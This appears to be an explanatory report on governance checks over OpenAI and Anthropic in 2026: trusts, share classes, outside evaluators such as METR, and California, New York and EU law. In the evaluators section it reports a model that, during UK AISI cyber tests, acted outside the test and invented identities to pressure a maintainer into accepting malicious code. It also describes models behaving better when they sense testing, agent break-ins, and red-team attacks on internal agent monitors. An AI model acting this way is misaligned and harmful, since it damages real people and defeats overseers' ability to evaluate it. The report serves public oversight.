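Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in federal court in August 2024. He argued that Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI answered that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit company, had wanted to control it himself, and was now trying to hurt a competitor.

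In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. People have a limited number of years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the harm. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises. Musk said he would appeal, but winning on timing would probably just lead to more litigation about the merits.

The two attorneys general are now best placed to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. They could sue if the Foundation's directors neglected their duties, for example by allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. California can also enforce its memorandum in a San Francisco court. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and Bonta's office is investigating the Hugging Face incident. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the mission, even though they are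 its beneficiaries.

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation, so it would be awkward for them to attack the whole structure now, unless OpenAI had given them false information. They also learn about most decisions only after they are made. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. These meetings are useful for spotting a pattern of neglect, but they are far too infrequent to stop a release.

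### What a stock listing would change

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, and Altman later ruled out 2026. Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation would still appoint the directors through its Class N shares.

A stock market listing would make the Foundation's control harder to use. Investors would see within minutes how far a halted release had lowered the share price, and some might sue. Issuing new shares would also shrink the Foundation's stake. If it fell to 15%, the other shareholders could remove a director with about 78% of their own votes, down from 90%. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing.

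A listing could also make public some of the SSC's powers, and perhaps the terms of its contract. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its governance and the main risks to investors, and a committee that can halt its most valuable product is clearly one of those risks.

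## Can Anthropic's trust stop the company it oversees?

Anthropic has no nonprofit above it, but its founders gave a similar oversight role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trust has no known power to halt a release itself. It depends on the four of Anthropic's seven directors whom it elects and can remove to stop anything dangerous.

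### From one director to four

When Anthropic closed a funding round in 2023, it created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave all of them to the trust. Unlike an ordinary trust, which looks after property for particular people, Anthropic's is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a stated purpose. John Morley, a Yale law professor, and two practising lawyers explained the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money.

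The trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but it has rarely had four in place. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), lists three in early October: Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Narasimhan had joined in April, so the trust had four directors for less than two months.

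That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split along those lines, he would have won.

The trust also gets advance notice of certain major decisions. Under the same charter, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors, or replace them, before the company acts.

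The public has no obvious way to make the trustees do their job. Under the 2023 design, the company could enforce the trust agreement, and so could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. Investors might therefore take legal action against trustees they considered too cautious, but people harmed by an unsafe model would have no right to enforce the agreement. At OpenAI, two attorneys general can at least sue on the public's behalf.

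### Who the trustees are

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Lichtenberg lists four trustees in late October 2026, with one seat empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
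- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

The trustees are accomplished people who don't need Anthropic for their careers, but none is known mainly for work on controlling advanced AI. The first group of trustees, in 2023, included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but he left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

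This matters less than it would at OpenAI, because the trustees choose directors and don't review models. Bernanke is probably a good judge of whether someone would stand up to a chief executive. But to know when a director should have done so and didn't, the trustees need to understand the evidence the director saw. They could hire technical advisers, which would be much easier than finding five trustees who understand both boards and alignment.

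Turnover makes the trust's job harder. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust, but by October he was no longer a trustee. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees had served for less than five months when Anthropic filed to go public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on the trust.

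### Five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, divides the company's stock into five classes, three of which carry votes but no share of the profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits? | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the vote in total |
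| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust, which has a single share | No | Electing and removing four directors |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which has a single share | No | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

General matters include electing the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If the founders agree, they win every vote on these matters, even if every other shareholder opposes them. The prospectus says that buyers of Class A shares generally "will not be able to affect the outcome".

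In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would have extra votes for the first time. Until the listing, holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elected a third. The founders now control all three seats. The trust kept its four, so the new share took power mainly from outside investors.

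The founders' votes no longer depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. By those figures, the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2% in total, but they would still have 50.1% of the general vote. Founders may also be able to keep the votes attached to some shares they give away. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the listing documents include two irrevocable agreements that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities.

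No founder controls the Class F share alone. Four of the seven founders could vote it against Dario Amodei. If no majority agrees on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, which leaves the decision to other shareholders. These rules limit Amodei's power, and Mark Zuckerberg faces no equivalent at Meta. But the founders have worked together for years, and two of them are brother and sister. Dina (2026) notes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the arrangement leaves out one co-founder.

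### When the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once the group has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then decide general votes and elect the three directors whose election had depended on the founders. The trust would still elect the other four, because its share has no expiry date.

At that point Anthropic would also change how it elects its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the directors would be split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Only two or three of the seven seats would come up for election in a normal year, so an investor seeking to change the company's direction would have to wait, and could not win a majority through ordinary elections while the trust kept its four seats.

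Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. If so, the trust may have its greatest power only after the people who designed the trust have left, and perhaps long after superintelligence arrives. The founders are mostly in mid-career, and the most important decisions may come within a few years, while the trust still shares power with them.

### Who can overrule the trust

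Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and his co-authors called this a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. A failsafe makes some sense, because trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue some strange aim, and nobody else could remove them. But investors could also use it against trustees who were doing what they should.

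Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* records that an older charter let shareholders override the trust with 85% of their voting power, or with 75% of a class of founders' shares. By October 2026 the charter had no such rule. The post by loops describes a way to turn the trust's share into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

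Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus later that month. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. These accounts differ about who must agree. The 85% rule dates from before the founders and employees had special shares, so it is a poor basis for calculating how many votes the founders would need now.

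If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's survival in a serious dispute could depend on Anthropic's staff. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision in 2023, but Anthropic's could do something similar by voting, without risking their jobs. They might well side with founders they know over trustees they have barely met, particularly if the dispute was hurting the share price.

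Still, an override that needs the employees is better than one the founders could use alone. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its approach to safety, and some have publicly said that AI might kill everyone. Employees could refuse to help the founders remove a trust that was trying to slow the company down. However, Rijo reports that employees who leave for a rival lose their Class E stock, so a researcher who joined a competitor in protest would give up a vote against the founders.

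### A disputed release at Anthropic

If the dispute in the OpenAI example happened at Anthropic, with Dario Amodei wanting to release the model and some of his researchers objecting, different people would handle it.

Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, Amodei and the company's responsible scaling officer made the decision and had to share it, with the evidence, with the board and the trust before going ahead. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the examples of advance notice in its pre-listing charter don't include an ordinary release. The trustees might therefore depend on management, a director or a worried employee to tell them in time.

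Once the trustees knew, they couldn't simply order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says that the trust can stop company decisions, but for an ordinary release it would probably have to do so through its directors.

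If all four of the trust's directors were in place and opposed the release, they could outvote the other three, order Amodei to wait, and dismiss him as chief executive if he refused. He would keep his seat on the board, because the founders choose who fills it. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the vote might tie three to three, and Amodei would win if the old tie-break rule still applied.

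The case is harder if the trust's own directors side with Amodei. The trustees could then replace them, but with only four trustees in office, they might split two against two. If they agreed, they could replace a director the same day, provided Anthropic's charter keeps Delaware's default rule for the Class T share. That rule lets someone who holds every share in a class vote by signing a document, without calling a meeting.

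Finding a replacement would take longer, because the trustees would need someone who understood the dispute, had no conflicts of interest and was willing to join a famous company in the middle of a fight. If the trust dismissed two of its four directors before finding replacements, the other two would be outnumbered by the three directors chosen by the founders. According to Zinner, one of the trust's seats needs an additional approval, so the trustees may not be able to fill it on their own.

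Preparation could cut all of this to a few days, but Kreps's seat was empty for months, which suggests that the trust had no replacement ready in 2026. A release can happen faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing its cyber rating. A new board at Anthropic could withdraw a model after release, because the company doesn't publish its models' weights, but it couldn't undo attacks that people had already carried out with the model.

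The trust has one advantage over OpenAI's committee. A board can halt a training run or stop staff from using a model internally, whereas OpenAI's published terms explicitly give the committee power over releases. The trustees could choose directors who care about decisions made long before a release, and ask them to demand regular reports on internal use.

There is no public case of the trust removing a director or forcing Anthropic to delay a model. It has used its power to appoint directors, but nobody knows how it would behave in a dispute. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, has requested two delays and got them.

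### The board's committees

In late October, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan's drug-industry background is relevant because drug companies have to show regulators that their products are safe before selling them. But with two part-time members, the committee will depend heavily on what management tells it. It also has no known veto over a release, so to stop one, its members would have to persuade the rest of the board.

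The membership of the committee that nominates directors is more worrying. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to control nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one shareholder or group elects most of the board. The trust's power to elect a majority makes Anthropic one. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. She is Anthropic's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister.

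The trustees must also notify this committee before appointing a new trustee. One of the founders can therefore learn who may join the body that is supposed to oversee them, and can object. She has no known veto, and a company could have innocent reasons to check a candidate for conflicts of interest. But trustees who have to work with the founders may avoid a candidate the founders dislike. A majority of trustees would have to be willing to ignore an objection, and they could show this by appointing someone who had publicly criticised the company.

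Nasdaq can exempt a controlled company from some of its rules partly because a controlling shareholder has the power to protect itself. At Anthropic, the controlling shareholder is a trust meant to protect the public, yet the exemption its control allows has given the founders more room to influence nominations.

### How well the design protects a cautious decision

Anthropic's trustees have much less financial reason to tolerate risk than the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, which owns a large stake in the company it oversees. The trustees own no stake in Anthropic and don't sit on its board. If they halted a model and the share price fell by half, many people would be angry with them, but they would lose no money of their own.

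The founders' share also protects the company from outside investors. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering, and none of their shares carries a general vote. A hedge fund that wanted Anthropic to release models faster couldn't win a board seat if the founders opposed it. The paper that Fortune describes rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but doesn't treat the conflict between mission and profit as solved.

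Investors can still apply pressure in other ways. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit and purpose if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, the threshold was about 22,500 shares. A suit over too much caution would be hard to win, but it could make directors nervous. Shareholders who cared about safety could use the same rule to sue over too little caution.

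Suppliers may have more influence than shareholders. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so delaying a valuable model could cost Anthropic some of that funding as well as sales. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used such terms to pressure the company. The listing gave Anthropic some room to be cautious, because the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales and had about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 30. But its longer-term commitments came to roughly $900 billion, and it can't pay those without selling a great deal of AI.

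Some legal scholars doubt that any company structure can withstand the pressure of so much money. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School questioned whether clever corporate governance could restrain the profit motive. He discussed Anthropic's prospectus in November 2026 with Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. Frazier also has a point in calling the choice of trustees a gamble on their character. Nobody outside the trust can vote out a weak trustee in the ordinary way, and the other trustees may be reluctant to remove a colleague.

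That gamble was harder to judge because, for about three years, Anthropic asked the public to take comfort in a trust whose governing agreement it hadn't published. It published the agreement when it filed to sell shares to the public. Four days earlier, Bilanz was still calling the trust opaque. A company can have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, but they hardly apply to the rules for removing its overseers.

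Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they may be the best people to run the company. If they are cautious, the Class F share will help them resist investors who aren't. But the trust matters most if the founders are wrong. To overrule them at present, it would need four seated directors, a majority of its trustees and probably some support from employees. The trustees could improve their chances without changing any legal document by filling every seat, keeping a list of people ready to serve and hiring someone who can interpret the safety evidence for them.

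## What can outside evaluators see, and what can they do about it?

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees learn about a model mainly from the company that built it. Outside evaluators, who test models or review a developer's safety claims, can give them and the public a second source of evidence. In 2026 evaluators saw more of the leading companies' internal work than before, but none is known to have gained the power to stop any of it.

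### Three levels of access

Some evaluators get only a finished model. They can measure what it does, but have to take the company's word for how it trained the model and how its staff use it. METR, a Californian nonprofit that does much of this work, lists two such pre-release tests from 2026 in its *Updates*, one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model may also behave better when it notices it is being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes.

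An evaluator with more access can review the company's written argument that its models are safe and some of the private evidence behind it. An evaluator with the most access works inside the company, with much the same tools and data as an employee. The table compares the three levels of access, using METR's work as the example.

| | Testing a finished model | Reviewing a risk report | Working inside the company |
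|---|---|---|---|
| What METR sees | The model, sometimes including its written reasoning | The company's argument and some private evidence | Internal data, tools and staff |
| Who pays | METR's donors, though companies give it free use of models | METR's donors | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies desks, equipment and free use of models |
| What the company can remove | Depends on the agreement | In October 2026 Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review | Non-public information, but METR can say that the company removed it |
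| Can METR stop anything? | No | No | No |

Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' fees. But it still needs their permission to publish some of what it learns, and the terms vary a lot. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

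Evaluators can also tell lawmakers what they know. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president briefed senators on the Hugging Face break-in and similar cases.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic now publishes risk reports in place of its old promise to pause, so it matters whether anyone competent checks them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed, partly because of its own tests, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish the claim. The company had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

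The October review dealt with a more important claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

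This isn't very reassuring, because if a model is safe only because it is weak, it gets less safe as it improves, and Anthropic is working hard to improve it. The review was also fairly light, since METR had only the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions before publication.

### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

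METR's next project went much deeper. A team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending on October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and to the unreleased models.

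METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends a lot on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

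Readers can't check most of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason, because publishing ways to speed up research would make the race worse. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement, though METR at least listed what it couldn't discuss.

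Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but a company that can cancel a check can prevent an unfavorable finding instead of having to redact it. A check like this could have settled whether OpenAI gave its superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

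METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement may have been literally true, but "about two" would have been more informative.

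METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR may not have caused the announcement, but Anthropic would have found it awkward to stay silent after the review.

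The October and November findings are more worrying together than separately. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were limited, and then estimated that Anthropic was removing those limits about twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

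### Have the companies let evaluators in?

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators ongoing access in September, and Anthropic began providing it within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for METR and named two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees received equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

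OpenAI's best-documented step is smaller. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. These exercises were clearly worthwhile, but a three-week visit gives evaluators much less than ongoing access would.

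Outside scrutiny can help before the evaluators have read anything. Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which its models had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff found the set, which contained a fourth break-in, while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

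Giving outsiders access creates a security risk, because thieves can attack the evaluator instead of the developer. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key METR had for using public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. During the November assessment, METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

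METR's findings were unwelcome enough that it is hard to believe METR is covering for Anthropic. But Gyges is right about authority, and METR has said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Some people now treat METR as an auditor or overseer, but according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight.

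### What government institutes can test

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can test models before and after release. Taxpayers fund them, so no company can cut their funding. But they test by agreement with the developers, so a company can refuse, or can hand over a model only days before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading companies had not given the British institute the early access they had promised. By the end of that year, the two institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The American review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is also optional for developers.

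Governments can check some things that private evaluators can't, such as whether a model knows classified facts about nuclear weapons. They can also publish bad news, as the British institute did in August 2026 when it reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5, run with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. For example, it invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code.

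The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. Although it was publicly funded and independent, it made a mistake that several companies had also made.

### The companies' planned standards body

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning an American industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by The Information, says they hope to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027. It would support evaluators inside companies and help set up a system for reporting incidents.

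The founders disagree about whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to independent evaluators. If the authority does the testing, it will need scarce experts and will have to judge the companies that created it. If it relies on independent evaluators, it will still have to decide who is qualified, what they may see and who pays them. Independent evaluation looks better, as long as the authority chooses the evaluator for each company.

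Demis Hassabis made a more definite proposal in July for an AI authority modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and formal requirements might follow. FINRA also depends on its industry for money, but it can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. Without similar powers, the AI authority could do little to a member that ignored it and nothing to a company that never joined. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that this kind of voluntary system depends on the public trusting enormous companies to police themselves.

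### When the audited company pays

Companies already pay the people who check their accounts, and this arrangement sometimes fails. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. It approved accounts that hid huge debts, and both firms collapsed. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also put a committee of each company's directors in charge of hiring the auditor and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

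Accenture would seem a doubtful choice under rules like these. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially, and Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic. But in December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to sell Claude to Accenture's clients, who might buy less if Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe.

The best evidence that such conflicts matter comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the change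 in payment alone mattered.

METR avoids the payment problem by taking no fees, but Anthropic can still deny it access. A multi-year access contract would help if it required the company to publish its reasons for ending it early.

Financial auditors have two other advantages. They check accounts against agreed rules, and a listed company that can't get their approval is in serious trouble with investors. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If an evaluator declined to endorse a model today, the company would be embarrassed but could still release it.

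### A supervisor who could say stop

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that his plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank can't stop its supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and ultimately has the power to act.

Bank supervisors also have more people. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 government examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, yet they failed to prevent a trading loss of more than $6 billion that year. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. Large teams with legal powers can still miss a problem or fail to act on it, so it would be unwise to expect much more from six people without those powers.

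Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor inside each developer, paid from a fund to which all the developers contribute. An independent body would run the fund. The supervisor could block three things:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

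They also want a named person on every consequential decision. Before anyone acted, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision could still be undone. The supervisor would read the full record, and the public would read a summary that named anyone who had overridden a warning. Every AI agent would also need a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date. This should make it harder for a warning to get lost between teams, as happened at OpenAI in the summer, though it would produce a lot of paperwork.

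A company could publish its decisions next week without anyone's agreement, but the stop authority would need a contract. Even then, the company could withdraw when the supervisor blocked something valuable. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the New York clearing house, through which banks examined each other before the United States had a central bank. The clearing house could suspend or expel a member, which was a serious threat because banks needed it to settle payments.

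AI developers have no equivalent club whose membership they need. The paper suggests that investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business. Cloud providers would have the most immediate power, but the largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all develop AI models or own shares in companies that do. The authors accept that lasting supervision would need a law. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt their plan.

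### Time to build and time to check

Even a supervisor with the authority to stop development needs enough time to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish, for every new generation of models, how long the models took to build and how long outsiders with full access needed to finish a review whose scope was fixed in advance. The developer would also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step. The supervisor would measure both times, since a company could easily understate the build time by starting the clock late.

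Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 50 days and one team takes 80 days to review each. The second model waits 30 days for its review to start, the third waits 60 and the fifth waits 120. This kind of backlog has been called "review debt". Hiring a second team would clear the queue, but the developer would still finish each model 30 days before getting the results for the previous one. To get those results in time, it would have to build more slowly or speed up reviews without making them less thorough.

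These two numbers would show whether checking was falling behind, but not whether a model is safe, because the speed of a review doesn't determine its quality. Anthropic has started waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. METR published its review of the research risks from Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, sixteen weeks later, and by then METR had tested a newer model.

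## What can governments and courts compel?

Evaluators such as METR see only what a developer agrees to show them, but governments can demand information and punish a company that withholds it. Two laws aimed at frontier developers, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, were in force in early December 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European law lets officials take a model off the market, but none of the three laws explicitly lets anyone halt a training run.

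The table draws on the text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), on the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and, for Europe, mainly on Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
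| Main companies covered | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before | The same thresholds | Providers of general models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | A summary of each model's training content |
| What they must report to officials | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries; their main owners, if privately held | Serious incidents without undue delay; documents on request |
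| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can anyone block a training run or a release? | No | No | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU, but has no explicit power over training |

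An operation is a single arithmetic step, so the thresholds measure how much computation went into a model. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one.

### What California and New York require

California's law makes a large developer follow its own safety framework. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google DeepMind and xAI made material edits without explanation in 2025, which the law now forbids. But the justification doesn't have to be good. After the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which the law allows as long as the company gives its reasons. Penalising broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less.

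The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban would be hard to enforce against careful wording. In August, for example, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, when its private estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The attorney general would have to show that a literally true statement was misleading, that the difference was material, and that the company couldn't reasonably have thought the wording was fair.

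SB 53 does cover models before release, which is one of its strengths. A developer has to assess the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that it gets round human oversight. The reporting rules are narrower. A critical safety incident must involve one of the following:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
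- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

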